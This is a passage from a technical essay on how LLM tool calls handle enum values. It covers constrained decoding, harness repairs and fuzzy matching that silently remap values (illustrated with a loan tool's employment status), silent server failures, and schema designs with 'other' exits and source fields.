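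Masking alone can't easily explain this result. The formula from Reddy and colleagues divides by numbers that are never greater than 1, so a mask can't lower the probability of a valid text. If the model wrote correct, valid entries 91.5% of the time without the mask, it should do at least as well with it, given the same prompt and settings. One possible explanation is that the decoder's grammar was narrower than the validator's. OpenAI's decoder, for example, fixes the order of the fields, while a JSON Schema validator accepts any order. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two programs for running models, and concludes that constraints are a property of the whole serving system. Builders therefore can't rely on a published figure for a model in place of a comparison on their own software, with and without enforcement.

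### What comes back without enforcement

Turning off constrained decoding brings back the faults it was designed to prevent. Anthropic warns that unconstrained output can have missing fields and wrong data types. On Ray's logic problems, the small models often had the right answer but put it in a malformed object, and only 33.3% of their outputs were valid without enforcement. OpenAI's model with 93% adherence would still have broken a complex schema about once in fourteen outputs. Ronacher describes a coding agent that stopped making malformed calls when strict mode was on.

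Strict mode is worth having for most arguments, but not for a field like the loan tool's status, where an off-list value is likely and a wrong one does harm. In such a field, rejecting the call is better than accepting a guess. The developer can declare the status as plain text and check it against the list afterwards, while keeping strict mode for the rest of the call. Another option is to add an "other" value to the enum.

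### Enums in OpenAI's realtime tools

Some developers report that strict mode has not always enforced the list. The clearest complaint is in *Realtime tools*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about its Realtime API, a service for spoken conversations with a model. A developer writes that the model sent values outside the enum even with strict mode on, and that their server rejected them. A second developer had seen the same problem. Their workaround was to give the voice model a single tool that takes a plain-language description, and have a different model turn that description into the real call. A reply asked for the identifier of a failed call so the team could investigate, but no fix appears in the thread.

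The Realtime API initially lacked this protection. In an early forum thread, *Realtime API - tool calling kinda weird?*, a developer found that the strict setting produced an error. In another, *Realtime API: workaround for lack of Structured Output?*, someone apparently from OpenAI replied that support was planned but had no date. It isn't clear whether the problem persists. The complaint was about gpt-realtime, and OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* now uses gpt-realtime-2.1 as its example. OpenAI's help centre limits the strict guarantee to "supported models and request configurations", so developers can't assume it covers every service.

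Ordinary function calls have drawn similar complaints. In *Strict mode does not enforce the JSON schema?*, a developer reported that the model copied an invalid example call from their system prompt most of the time, even in strict mode. One reply blamed parallel calls, which fits the limitation OpenAI had announced in 2024.

The developer's method can also quickly check whether any model and service enforce an enum. The tester declares an enum with two values, prompts the model to write a third, and looks at the raw call. A single call containing the third value shows that the list is not enforced. If the value never appears in many attempts, enforcement is likely but not certain, because the model may be following the schema without being forced to.

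## When the software around the model changes the value

The input a tool receives often differs from what the model wrote in the raw call. The harness may repair the call before running it, and the server behind the tool may reinterpret the input it receives. These changes are easier to find than a model's choices because they follow fixed rules that a developer can read in the code, but the rules keep running on every call even when no one has checked them for a long time.

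### What harnesses repair

Many repairs change only a value's type. When a program expects an integer, Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, converts the string "123" to the number 123 by default, according to its *Strict Mode* documentation. Developers who want an error instead can turn on the library's strict mode, which is unrelated to the providers' setting of the same name. FastMCP, a framework for building Model Context Protocol servers, also converts such values by default in version 2, because some clients send "10" where a tool expects 10.

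Most such conversions normalise the value. According to Pydantic's *Conversion Table*, "yes" becomes true, and in an integer field 3.0 becomes 3 but 3.7 causes an error. An enum field accepts only input that converts to a listed value. Dates are less safe because, according to Pydantic's *Configuration*, the library by default guesses from the size of a bare number whether it counts seconds or milliseconds since the start of 1970. If a model writes 2026 as a number in a date-and-time field, meaning the year, the program gets a time in the first hour of 1970 and no error.

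Some libraries go further. The Rust agent framework sgr-agent, for example, rounds 3.7 to 4. When the schema expects a list, it splits a string at the commas, so "Washington, DC" becomes two places. *Parameter Coercion*, design advice from the vendor Arcade, recommends that tools accept dates such as "yesterday", which works only if the tool knows the user's time zone.

Harnesses also repair argument names. Ronacher found in Claude Code's client code that it accepts `path` for `file_path` and `old_str` for `old_string`. An alias like this is safe if it can refer to only one argument. Without an alias, the value may be lost. Red Hat describes parsers that expect the label "arguments", receive "parameters" instead, and run the tool with empty or wrong values. Its article gives no figures on how often this happens.

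Unknown names are a bigger problem, because deleting one can delete information. By default, Pydantic ignores any field that the program hasn't declared. Suppose the model adds a qualification of its own to the loan call:

```json
{ "amount": 8000, "employment_status": "employed", "on_unpaid_leave": true }
```

The loan schema forbids undeclared fields, so a validator that follows it would reject this call. But if the harness loads the call into a Pydantic model with default settings, Pydantic drops the third field, and the lender's software receives what looks like an ordinary application from an employed person. With `extra='forbid'`, Pydantic raises an error instead.

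Software may also fill in fields that the model left out. When a call omits an optional argument, FastMCP uses the default that the tool's developer wrote, which is ordinary programming. sgr-agent also fills in fields that have no default. A comment in its code mentions only required fields, but the code fills any missing declared field with an empty string, list or object, depending on its type. In a restaurant booking, an empty list of allergies reads as "no allergies", although the model may never have asked about them. *Crate schema_coerce*, the documentation for a similar library called schema-coerce, does describe that library's conversion as "lossy".

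A call can also break off in the middle, and agent-harness-rs, another Rust library, tries to complete it by closing open quotation marks and brackets. If it can recover nothing, it passes on an empty set of arguments because "empty args beat a failed turn", according to a comment in the code. If the loan call gives the status first and the connection fails after the first two digits of 8000, closing the bracket produces a valid application for 80 euros.

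BAML, a programming language for working with models, combines many of these repairs in one parser. The parser looks for the smallest change that makes the model's output fit the schema. Gupta lists some of the edits in *Prompting vs JSON Mode vs Function Calling vs Constrained Generation vs SAP*. The parser adds missing brackets, corrects misnamed keys, deletes extra ones and puts a single string into a list. Gupta's company makes BAML, and he acknowledges his bias.

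Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, leaves the repair to a function that the developer supplies. When a call fails to parse, the function receives the error, the conversation and the schema, and returns a new call. AI SDK's *ToolCallRepairError* lists an unknown tool name and invalid input as the usual triggers. An off-list value is invalid input, so "on_unpaid_leave" would trigger the repair. Developers commonly have a model generate arguments that fit the schema, an approach that AI SDK Agents' *Tool Call Repair* (2025) presents as a ready-made pattern. That model can choose only from the same four statuses, so the repair removes the error by replacing the first model's accurate value with a less accurate one.

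### How "underemployed" becomes "unemployed"

Fuzzy matching replaces an unlisted string with the listed string most like it. sgr-agent first looks for a listed value that differs only in capitalisation. If there is none, it scores every listed value:

```
similarity = 1 - (edits / length of the longer string)
```

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If the highest-scoring value has a score of at least 0.6, the code overwrites what the model wrote with that value. It doesn't record the old value or the score.

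Suppose an applicant works ten hours a week and is looking for more, and the model writes "underemployed". Deleting three letters (d, e and r) gives "unemployed". The longer word has 13 letters, so the similarity is 1 - 3/13, or 0.77. "Employed" needs five deletions and scores 0.62. The lender's software therefore treats an applicant who has a job as having none.

The same formula gives these scores for three values a model might write:

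| Model writes | employed | self_employed | unemployed | retired | Tool receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| underemployed | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.31 | unemployed |
| not_employed | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.25 | self_employed |
| on_unpaid_leave | below 0.45 | below 0.45 | below 0.45 | below 0.45 | on_unpaid_leave, unchanged |

The second row is worse than the first because it records an applicant without a job as self-employed. Changing "not" to "self" takes four edits, the same number needed to reach "employed" or "unemployed", but "self_employed" is one character longer than the original value, so it scores slightly higher. The value for unpaid leave resembles nothing on the list, so it is left unchanged and a later check can reject it. Fuzzy matching causes harm when an off-list value happens to look like a listed one, and in this list most of the meaning is in the first few letters.

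A higher threshold doesn't solve this. One of sgr-agent's tests requires it to correct "Gren" to "Green". Those two words have a similarity of 0.8, the same as "unemployed" and "employed". If a form lists "employed" but not "unemployed", any threshold that allows the colour correction also allows "unemployed" to be changed to "employed".

Some developers avoid edit distance for this reason. In *tool-arg-fuzzy-rs*, Katta describes a matcher he wrote after a model sent "north_america" to a tool that listed "NorthAmerica". It tries an exact match, then a match that ignores capitals, underscores and hyphens, then a shared beginning, then a shared part. If two listed values fit equally well, it returns nothing, and the developer decides what happens next. The step that ignores capitals and separators is close to pure normalisation. The later steps can still choose the wrong value, because a match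 may be unique only among the listed values. With the regions in Katta's example, "South" can match only "SouthAmerica", even if the user asked about South Africa.

### Invented keys in newer Claude models

Ronacher's July 2026 account shows how differently two harnesses can treat the same malformed call. He was investigating a fault in Pi, a coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that aren't in the schema, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. In the rejected calls he inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte, and only the extra field was wrong.

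The fault depended heavily on context. It never appeared when he gave the model a fresh one-line request, and he needed another user's transcripts to reproduce it. When he continued one of that user's sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the rate, and the fault never occurred in his runs with strict mode on. Older Claude models and the OpenAI coding models he tried didn't show it. The 20% figure comes from one session on one model, so it isn't a general error rate.

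Claude Code would have accepted many of these calls. Its client silently filters out unexpected keys and has retry paths for calls it can't read. It doesn't use strict mode, and Ronacher presumes this is because Anthropic limits the complexity of strict schemas.

Ronacher's strongest hypothesis is that forgiving harnesses train models to make sloppy calls. If Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something like it, a call with a stray field still completes the task and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage the stray field. Claude Code's edit tool also has an optional field, `replace_all`, alongside the old and new texts. A model used to that tool might expect an extra field in Pi's tool too, and invent a new name for it each time. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what its training environments contain. The comparison between older and newer models fits the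 hypothesis, but many other things changed between those models. A direct test would train two copies of a small open model, one in a harness that repairs calls and the other in one that rejects them.

The hypothesis concerns names, but a training harness that matched enum values fuzzily could reward off-list values in the same way.

### Empty results, dropped filters and changed values

A call that leaves the harness intact can still go wrong on the server. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four calls to a people-search service, all of which returned a success status and no error:

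| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| vice_president | "51,200" | 0 |
| vp | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| vp | no filter | 160,884 |

This service uses "vp" for vice president and a comma to write a range. The second call is a silent empty, in which the server doesn't recognise the value and returns no rows, as if no such people existed. The third is a silent drop, and more than four in five of its records fall outside the size range the caller asked for. Li and colleagues consider the drop more dangerous than the empty result because, like the page of used cars, it looks like a success.

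In a silent coercion, the server changes the value into a different one and acts on that. Of the three, only this is silent remapping in the strict sense. One line of Python in the lender's software would be enough:

```python
factor = INCOME_FACTORS.get(status, INCOME_FACTORS["employed"])
```

The line looks up the status in a table of income factors, and if the status isn't there, it uses the factor for "employed". An applicant whose status arrives as "on_unpaid_leave" gets the same assessment as someone on full pay. A developer who declares the status as plain text, so that the decoder doesn't force a choice, has to check it against the list before this line runs.

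To tell the outcomes apart, the researchers compared calls with accepted and altered values against a call without the argument. If the altered value returned nothing while the accepted one returned rows, they recorded a silent empty. If the altered value returned the same results as the call without the argument, they recorded a silent drop. Results that matched neither counted as silent coercion. They repeated the call without the argument to catch services whose results change on their own, as when one count went from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042.

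They scored 219 altered calls on 71 arguments from 27 vendors. The alterations imitate what a model might plausibly write, such as a synonym, different capitals, a number out of range or a misspelt argument name. Leaving aside the calls that the servers interpreted correctly, the outcome depended on how the vendor had published the rule:

| How the vendor states the rule | Honest error | Silent failure |
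|---|---|---|
| In the schema, where software can check it | 111 | 0 |
| Only in the description, in prose | 17 | 44 |

The first row is weaker evidence about vendors than it seems. In 110 of those 111 cases, the error came from the validator of Monid, the platform between the researchers and the vendors, and the altered call never reached the vendor's server. The same servers might have failed silently if they had received those calls. The row does show that a validator can catch a broken rule when the schema contains that rule. The second row is evidence about vendors, because a validator can't enforce a rule written only in prose, so those calls reached the servers.

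The true share of silent failures may be higher. The researchers excluded 42 arguments that didn't change the results even with an accepted value, and the server may always ignore some of these. They also discarded 17 apparent coercions at services whose results varied between calls. This was the right decision, but it leaves little evidence about how often real coercion happens.

Misspelt argument names were often ignored even with the validator in place. When the researchers sent an undeclared argument to five services through the same platform, one rejected it and four ignored it. A harness that keeps unknown fields could therefore pass on a field like `on_unpaid_leave`, and the service could still ignore it.

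### What users heard about the empty results

Silent empty results harm users only if the model's answer presents them as fact. This happened in 41% of zero-row runs, where the answer stated that no such people exist. Most answers included some caveat, and Li and colleagues concede that their results don't support the view that agents blindly report false results. But 26 of the 94 answers stated, without any caveat, that no such people exist. One model's answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another model's answers stated that there were no such people in 9 of its 10 runs, never with a caveat, and several of them were just "0".

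Some of the careful answers came close to identifying the cause. When asked the same question about engineers, a Claude model listed three possible reasons for the empty result, including that the department filter might need a different value. That was right, but the user could not change the filter.

A language model sorted the answers into these categories. It was told in its instructions that the zero came from a vocabulary mismatch, not a real absence, which may have made it more likely to label an answer as a false denial. The clearest false denials can be identified without the model, though, because millions of people work in engineering in the United States.

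Li and colleagues suggest that an agent repeat an empty search without the filter. This works well for detecting a silent drop, because the two counts match when the server ignores the filter. It gives weaker evidence of a silent empty than they claim. If the search returns 42 million people without the filter and none with it, the server probably didn't recognise the value. But a filter for a rare job in a small town could correctly return zero. A better comparison is to repeat the search with a value the service is known to accept. Neither comparison suits the loan tool, because every extra call submits another application.

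### The dispute over tolerance

BAML's documentation justifies its parser with a rule that Jon Postel wrote into a 1980 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols: "Be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Different people were writing programs that had to communicate, and a receiver that rejected every small deviation would have cut off much of the network.

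For tool calls, tolerance mostly saves time and money. Gupta notes that sending an error back to the model adds unbounded delay and cost, and Katta adds that some systems run offline and can't ask again. Gupta's tests also show that a tolerant parser could recover many calls from the models of about two years ago. On 1,000 function-calling problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 19.8% with OpenAI's own function calling and 92.4% with BAML's parser. These figures are dated and come from the vendor itself. A parser helps much less where strict mode guarantees the shape of a call.

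RFC 9413, which the Internet Architecture Board published in 2023, criticizes the rule, arguing that tolerance can make a protocol worse over time. If receivers quietly accept a deviation, the programmer who caused it never finds out. Other programs come to depend on it, and new ones have to reproduce the fault to be compatible. The RFC recommends correcting the specification and the faulty programs instead of working around them indefinitely. Ronacher's hypothesis describes the same process, with model training in place of programmers.

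Distinguishing normalisation from remapping resolves much of the disagreement. Under the 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol, which Postel edited, receivers should accept technical errors as long as the meaning is still clear. That condition allows reading "north_america" as "NorthAmerica" but not "underemployed" as "unemployed", so Postel's rule, in this fuller form, doesn't support fuzzy matching on a field like employment status.

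Even a correct repair can hide evidence of a problem. If forty applicants in a month call themselves underemployed, the lender could learn from forty rejected calls that its list lacks a category. With fuzzy matching in front of the validator, the lender sees no errors, and its monthly statistics count those applicants as unemployed. The developer also loses the first sign that a new model version formats its calls differently. Katta acknowledges this tradeoff, writing that fuzzy recovery "trades feedback signal for user experience".

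The AI SDK repair pattern is presented as a way to fix a failed call without extra turns that "pollute message history". A shorter history saves tokens, but then neither the model nor a later investigator can see that the call failed. The pattern can partly remedy this by sending a description of the repair to the user's application.

A logged repair is defensible when the original value has only one plausible reading and the log keeps that value. agent-harness-rs meets part of this standard. It keeps a schema-guided repair only if the whole call then passes its check, and it returns a list of what it changed. But each entry omits the original value and records only the kind of repair, the field, and the value's type before and after. When the code rewrites a file path, the entry reads "string" before and "string" after, so nobody can tell from it what the original path was.

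Logging also comes too late for some tools. The lender could find the "underemployed" error in a log next month, after it had already turned the applicant down. A repair that might change the meaning is acceptable only if the user can undo the tool's effects, as with a search, and the answer mentions the repair. For other calls, a harness can do what *repair_tool_call*, an R function in aisdk, does. It corrects the capitalization of a tool's name and sends every call that still fails to an "invalid" tool, which executes nothing that the model asked for.

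## Writing a schema with room for unlisted values

A developer can prevent many of these substitutions in the schema, before the model writes anything. The work has six steps:

1. Find out which values the tool really accepts and what each one means.
2. Declare them as an enum.
3. Add a way to say that none of them fits.
4. Keep the source value in a field of its own.
5. Remove arguments that the model can't know.
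6. Version the list and plan for values that change.

### Listing and declaring the values

The list should come from the tool's code or database, because the documentation may leave values out, as it did with "cpo" in the car search. Copying the list from a similar tool is also risky. Li and colleagues found another car service that accepts "certified", which returned nothing in the first service.

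Each value also needs a definition. In its guide to function calling, OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function with only the information the model gets, and adding the answers to any questions the intern asks. An intern at the lender would probably ask about people on leave. JSON Schema's `enum` keyword holds only the values, so the definitions go in the description:

```json
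"employment_status": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["employed", "self_employed", "unemployed", "retired"],
  "description": "employed: draws a wage now. unemployed: has no job to go back to. ..."
}
```

Li and colleagues audited the descriptions of 2,501 public web services and found that only 7.5% of the 721,320 parameters declare an enum, while 15.2% declare any constraint that software can check, such as a format or a numeric limit. These figures overstate the problem, because a parameter for a name or a search phrase shouldn't have an enum. But 40.1% of the descriptions contain at least one rule in prose that is missing from the schema.

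In this collection, 0.3% of parameters had a list of accepted terms that appeared only in prose, compared with 2.4% of the 1,966 parameters that the researchers audited on Monid. The researchers think this is probably because programs generate many public descriptions from source code, which already contains the list, while people write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, generating the schema from the code would avoid most of the problem. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) similarly tells developers to stop restating in prose the rules that their code already defines.

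### What the enum fixes

Li and colleagues tested the remedy by giving models two versions of each schema, which differed only in whether the accepted terms appeared as an enum. With the enum, failures on the department argument fell from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89. Two other arguments already had their terms written out in prose, so failures were already rare. They fell from 2 of 93 calls to 0 of 90 for one argument and from 7 of 85 to 1 of 86 for the other. In the tests with two more vendors, semantic downgrades fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

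All 23 downgrades came from the car search, and the enum that removed them included the right value, "cpo". The experiment therefore shows that models pick the right value when the schema lists it. It doesn't test the loan applicant's case, where every value in the enum is wrong and, under constrained decoding, the model can't write anything else.

Sigdel and Baral measured errors of form and errors of meaning separately. They wrote one definition of each tool and generated three versions from it: prose documentation, a JSON Schema, and the same schema with detailed error messages. All three contained the same constraints. A model with half a billion parameters attempted eight software-diagnosis tasks, using tools that search logs or run tests, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds and scored 276 runs, excluding 12 that timed out.

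| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't suit the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limits average seven steps, so nearly every step went wrong in all three versions. The schemas mainly replaced invalid calls with valid but unsuitable ones. Some of the increase in unsuitable calls was unavoidable, because the researchers could count a call as unsuitable only if it was valid. That count also includes wrong tool choices and repeated searches, so it isn't a count of remapped values. Even so, the results show that fewer validation errors don't mean the arguments are right.

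### Four ways to say "none of these"

The most familiar design adds "other" to the list and a text field beside it:

```json
"employment_status": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["employed", "self_employed", "unemployed", "retired", "other"]
},
"employment_status_other": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
```

For the loan applicant, the model should write "other" in the first field and "on unpaid leave" in the second. Staff can then read the text to see which categories the list lacks. But the model can fill in the two fields inconsistently, for example by writing "employed" in the first and "on unpaid leave" in the second, or by writing "other" and leaving the text blank.

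An if/then rule in JSON Schema can require the text when the status is "other". Caldeira uses such a rule in a demonstration bank tool to require an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. The Model Context Protocol has supported these rules in tool schemas since its July 2026 release. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs doesn't list if/then among the features of strict mode, so the harness should check the rule when strict mode is on.

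A nullable field needs less text:

```json
"employment_status": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["employed", "self_employed", "unemployed", "retired", null]
}
```

Here null has to appear in both lines, because a value must satisfy `type` and `enum` together. An example in OpenAI's guide allows null in `type` but leaves it out of the enum, so a standard validator would reject null. The larger problem is that the lender gets the same null from a woman on unpaid leave, an applicant who never mentioned work and one who declined to answer. A nullable field is good enough for missing values, but it discards any value that isn't on the list.

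The third design puts the outcome of the match in a separate status field:

```json
"employment_status": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "match": { "type": "string", "enum": ["listed"] },
        "value": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["employed", "self_employed", "unemployed", "retired"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["match", "value"],
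      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "match": { "type": "string", "enum": ["not_listed", "not_stated"] },
        "reason": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["match", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

With this schema the model can't write "not_listed" and "employed" together, because the second object has no value field. In Usman's (2026) tests in *PhantomFill*, Claude Opus 4.8 came up with a similar structure by itself. When it was asked to record a customer's mood from an untranscribed call, it ignored the required fields and returned an object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason.

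The model can still write "listed" and "employed" for the applicant on leave, and it may confuse "not_listed" with "not_stated". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, had models answer 17 questions about each of several thousand hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not_documented". Three differently worded prompts often led to different answers, and 68.6% of these disagreements were between "no" and "not_documented". If the lender handles "not_listed" and "not_stated" the same way, the schema needs only one of them.

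The last design removes the enum and leaves the check to the harness:

```json
"employment_status": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Write employed, self_employed, unemployed or retired if its definition fits. Otherwise copy the applicant's own words."
}
```

A string field lets the model qualify its answer. In Usman's test with the untranscribed call, GPT-5.5 invented a mood in all 20 trials when it had to choose from an enum. In the string field for a customer quotation, it never invented a quotation and wrote that none was available. The disadvantage is that the model may write "full-time employee", which an exact comparison rejects even though the meaning is clear. The design also depends entirely on the later check, and a developer who adds fuzzy matching there brings back the original fault.

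In all four designs, the harness has to stop the call when the model indicates that no listed value fits. The lender's software accepts neither "other" nor null, and the line of Python in the previous section would treat both as "employed". The application should instead go to a member of staff or back to the applicant with a question.

An "other" option with a text field is probably the best choice for the loan tool, because it is simple and keeps the applicant's words. The separate status field is worth the extra complexity when the right action depends on why no listed value was chosen.

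### Whether models take the exit

An exit is useful only if the model chooses it when nothing on the list fits. Usman's main test gave thirteen models a social media post with its numbers of likes and replies, but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. Any specific answer was therefore an invention. The models answered in prose, in a JSON form where every field offered an exit such as "insufficient_evidence", or in a form without exits. The table shows how often they invented a reaction:

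| Model | Prose | Form with exits | Form without exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Adding an option for unlisted values eliminated silent remapping for GPT-5.5 and made no difference for Sonnet. Haiku's remapping rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the schema at all. Opus often refused too, and these refusals break a program that expects JSON.

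Usman also ran five of the open models with constrained decoding and the exits still available. In about 200 trials, the models never used the exit for the crowd's mood, its themes or a sample reaction, but they used it 12 times for a field on how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models avoid the exit wherever using it would mean not giving an answer. The counts don't establish that, since controversy may be harder to guess. The test also differs from the loan case, where the applicant provided evidence that fits none of the statuses.

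Multiple-choice tests provide similar evidence for small models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered only 3.2% of questions correctly when "None of the Above" was the right answer, and picked a well-known name 67.5% of the time. Stronger models may also have trouble when the wrong choices are plausible, as they were in the human rights cases mentioned earlier.

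Low confidence is not a reliable substitute for an option that covers unlisted values. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested three decision models, which return a probability for each choice instead of text. When every choice was wrong, two of the models still answered every time, and their average probability for the top choice ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across the tests.

Some models choose the catch-all option too often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests frontier models on crisis and arms-control scenarios, added "None of the above" to a sample of its questions, with space for the model to write its own recommendation. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 on other topics. Coders could match most of the written recommendations to a listed option. The models had often combined several options or attached conditions to one. The coders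 could correct the overuse because they had the written recommendations, which a bare "other" would not have given them.

How often a model chooses "other" also depends on the model and the prompt. In Murin's study, models tagged the reason for each hospital admission using a list of 47 categories, including "other" and narrower catch-alls such as "infection_other". On the same 1,500 records, GPT-5.4 nano put 44.1% of its tags in catch-all categories, and the larger GPT-5.4 put 26.4%. With the smaller model, rewording the prompt changed the share of records tagged plain "other" from 27.8% to 16.6%. Murin had no correct labels, so the study can't show which rates are right. A lender that sees a sudden rise in "other" should therefore check whether someone changed the model before concluding that its applicants have changed.

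An unnecessary "other" takes a few minutes of staff time, but a missed one can lead the lender to decide an application on a false status, so it makes sense to accept some overuse. The lender can limit it by defining the values well and stating in the description when "other" applies.

### Keeping the applicant's own words

The "other" text field is empty whenever the model picks a listed value, so it can't reveal a semantic downgrade. A separate field for the source value can, if the model has to fill it every time:

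```json
"employment_status_source": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "The applicant's own words about her work, copied exactly."
}
```

If the model still writes "employed", the call also includes the quote "on unpaid leave", so a reviewer or a second program can compare the two. The model may misquote, so the harness should check that the quoted words appear in the applicant's message before storing them with the rest of the record.

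OpenAI's decoder follows the schema's field order, so if the source field comes first, the model copies the applicant's words just before it chooses a status. This may help it detect a mismatch, but there is little evidence either way. In one prompt, Murin asked for quotations before the answers, which produced about as many "other" tags as the plain prompt (27.8% and 26.2% of records).

Health records offer an established precedent. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging them, can store a concept such as a diagnosis as one or more codes together with a text field for what the clinician entered or meant. If no code fits, the record can contain the text alone:

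```json
{ "text": "on unpaid leave" }
```

The designer of a FHIR record also specifies how strictly each field must follow its list of codes. There are four levels, known as binding strengths:

| Binding strength | Rule |
|---|---|
| Required | The code must come from the list. |
| Extensible | The code must come from the list if one applies. Otherwise the sender may use another code or text. |
| Preferred | The standard recommends the list but doesn't demand it. |
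| Example | The list only illustrates what the field might contain. |

An enum can express only the first level. Adding "other" and a text field approximates the second level, which the loan tool needs. The levels also help explain why the people searches failed. The description "e.g. 'executive'" reads like an example binding, but the server treated its list as required.

FHIR still requires judgement, because a validator can check that a code is on the list, but not whether a sender who used text instead of a code overlooked one that applied. Language models make the same mistake, as they did in the nuclear scenarios.

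### Arguments to keep away from the model

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the application already knows. In its example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the refund function takes no order number and the code supplies it. The lender's harness can add the application number in the same way.

A shorter list of arguments also gives models fewer chances to invent values. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty arguments of a search tool, the models filled in 5.4 on average, and as many as 17, for a task that needed three. One model entered "\*" in every field it could see, although the documentation describes no such wildcard. When the tool showed only the three relevant arguments, the models filled in exactly three on average.

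Sometimes the model has to pass on a value without interpreting it. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) describes search experiments in which the prompt told GPT-4o-mini always to request nine results. The model did so in 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The engineers then replaced the number with an argument called "code", set to "dinosaur", which their search service translated into nine results and the experiment's other settings. The model passed the code correctly in all 1,135 calls.

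The engineers suggest that a model may try to improve a setting it understands, but can find nothing to improve in a meaningless word. That is plausible, but they also changed the argument's name and replaced a number with a word, and they never tested a code with a recognisable meaning, such as "top-k=9". They would prefer to hide such settings from the model entirely, but they used code words because agent frameworks often require the settings to appear in the tool's schema.

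If the applicant has already chosen a loan, the lender could use a code word for its pricing rules. A miscopied code word would be easy to catch because it probably wouldn't match any entry in the lookup table, whereas 10 in place of 9 is still a valid setting. Code words don't suit employment status, because the model has to understand the values to choose between them.

### When a value changes during a conversation

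Suppose the lender learns from its "other" texts that many applicants are on unpaid leave. It replaces "employed" with "employed_paid" and "employed_unpaid_leave" while some applicants are still talking to the assistant. Applications usually send OpenAI's models the tool definitions with each request, so the next request contains the new list. But the conversation may still contain earlier calls with "employed", and the developer's instructions may include an old example.

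The model may copy the old value from there. Without constrained decoding, the call fails validation and the harness can handle the error. With constrained decoding, the value can't end at "employed", so the model must continue with "_paid" or "_unpaid_leave". It may choose correctly if the applicant has mentioned her leave. If she has only said she has a job, it has to guess.

The opposite mismatch is harder to detect. If the harness keeps an old copy of the schema after the lender has updated its software, "employed" passes the harness's validation. Only the lender's software can detect the mismatch, and it won't if it assigns a default to unknown statuses.

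Whether software can safely convert an old value depends on the change:

| Change to the list | What to do with the old value |
|---|---|
| "unemployed" becomes "jobless", with the same definition | Convert it, because only the name has changed. |
| "employed" and "self_employed" merge into "working" | Convert it if the tool no longer needs the distinction. |
| "employed" splits into paid and on unpaid leave | Don't convert it. Use the source value or ask the applicant. |
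| "retired" disappears without a replacement | Reject it. |
| "employed" keeps its name but gets a new definition | Avoid this change and give the new meaning a new name. |

The last change is the most dangerous because old and new calls look identical. If the lender decides that "employed" now includes people on leave, no validator can detect which definition the model used.

A version number makes that visible. The harness should add it to the call, since it knows which schema it sent and the model would only be guessing:

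```json
{
  "name": "assess_loan",
  "schema_version": "2026-10",
  "arguments": {
    "amount": 8000,
    "employment_status_source": "on unpaid leave",
    "employment_status": "employed"
  }
}
```

If the lender's software uses a later version, it can look up how "employed" changed and refuse to convert it. The source value, "on unpaid leave", matches one of the two new statuses, so no further question is needed.

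OpenAI recommends generating the schema and the program's data types from the same source, or adding an automatic check that flags a change to either one. This keeps the two consistent within one codebase, but conversations already under way need a transition period. Caldeira recommends that developers moving to a stricter schema run it on a separate route alongside the old one, compare how many calls each rejects and how many the agent then repairs, and close the old route once the new one works. The lender could do the same with its new list and let open applications finish on the old route.

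## Rejecting a value and controlling the retry

Models still send off-list values after a developer has improved the schema, because they sometimes ignore enums and some rules can't be expressed as enums. Rejecting such a value stops the call, but the model usually tries again and can silently remap the input on its second attempt.

### Where to validate

Up to three layers can check a call. The harness comes first, then sometimes a gateway, and finally the tool. A gateway is a service, such as Monid, that passes calls on to many vendors' tools.

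| Layer | What it can check | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The call against its copy of the schema, and against the applicant's own words | Whether the lender has changed its list since, or whether a record exists |
| Gateway | The call against the published schema, in the same way for every vendor | The conversation, and any rule that appears only in prose |
| Tool | The call against current records and rules that exist only in code | What the applicant said, unless the call includes it |

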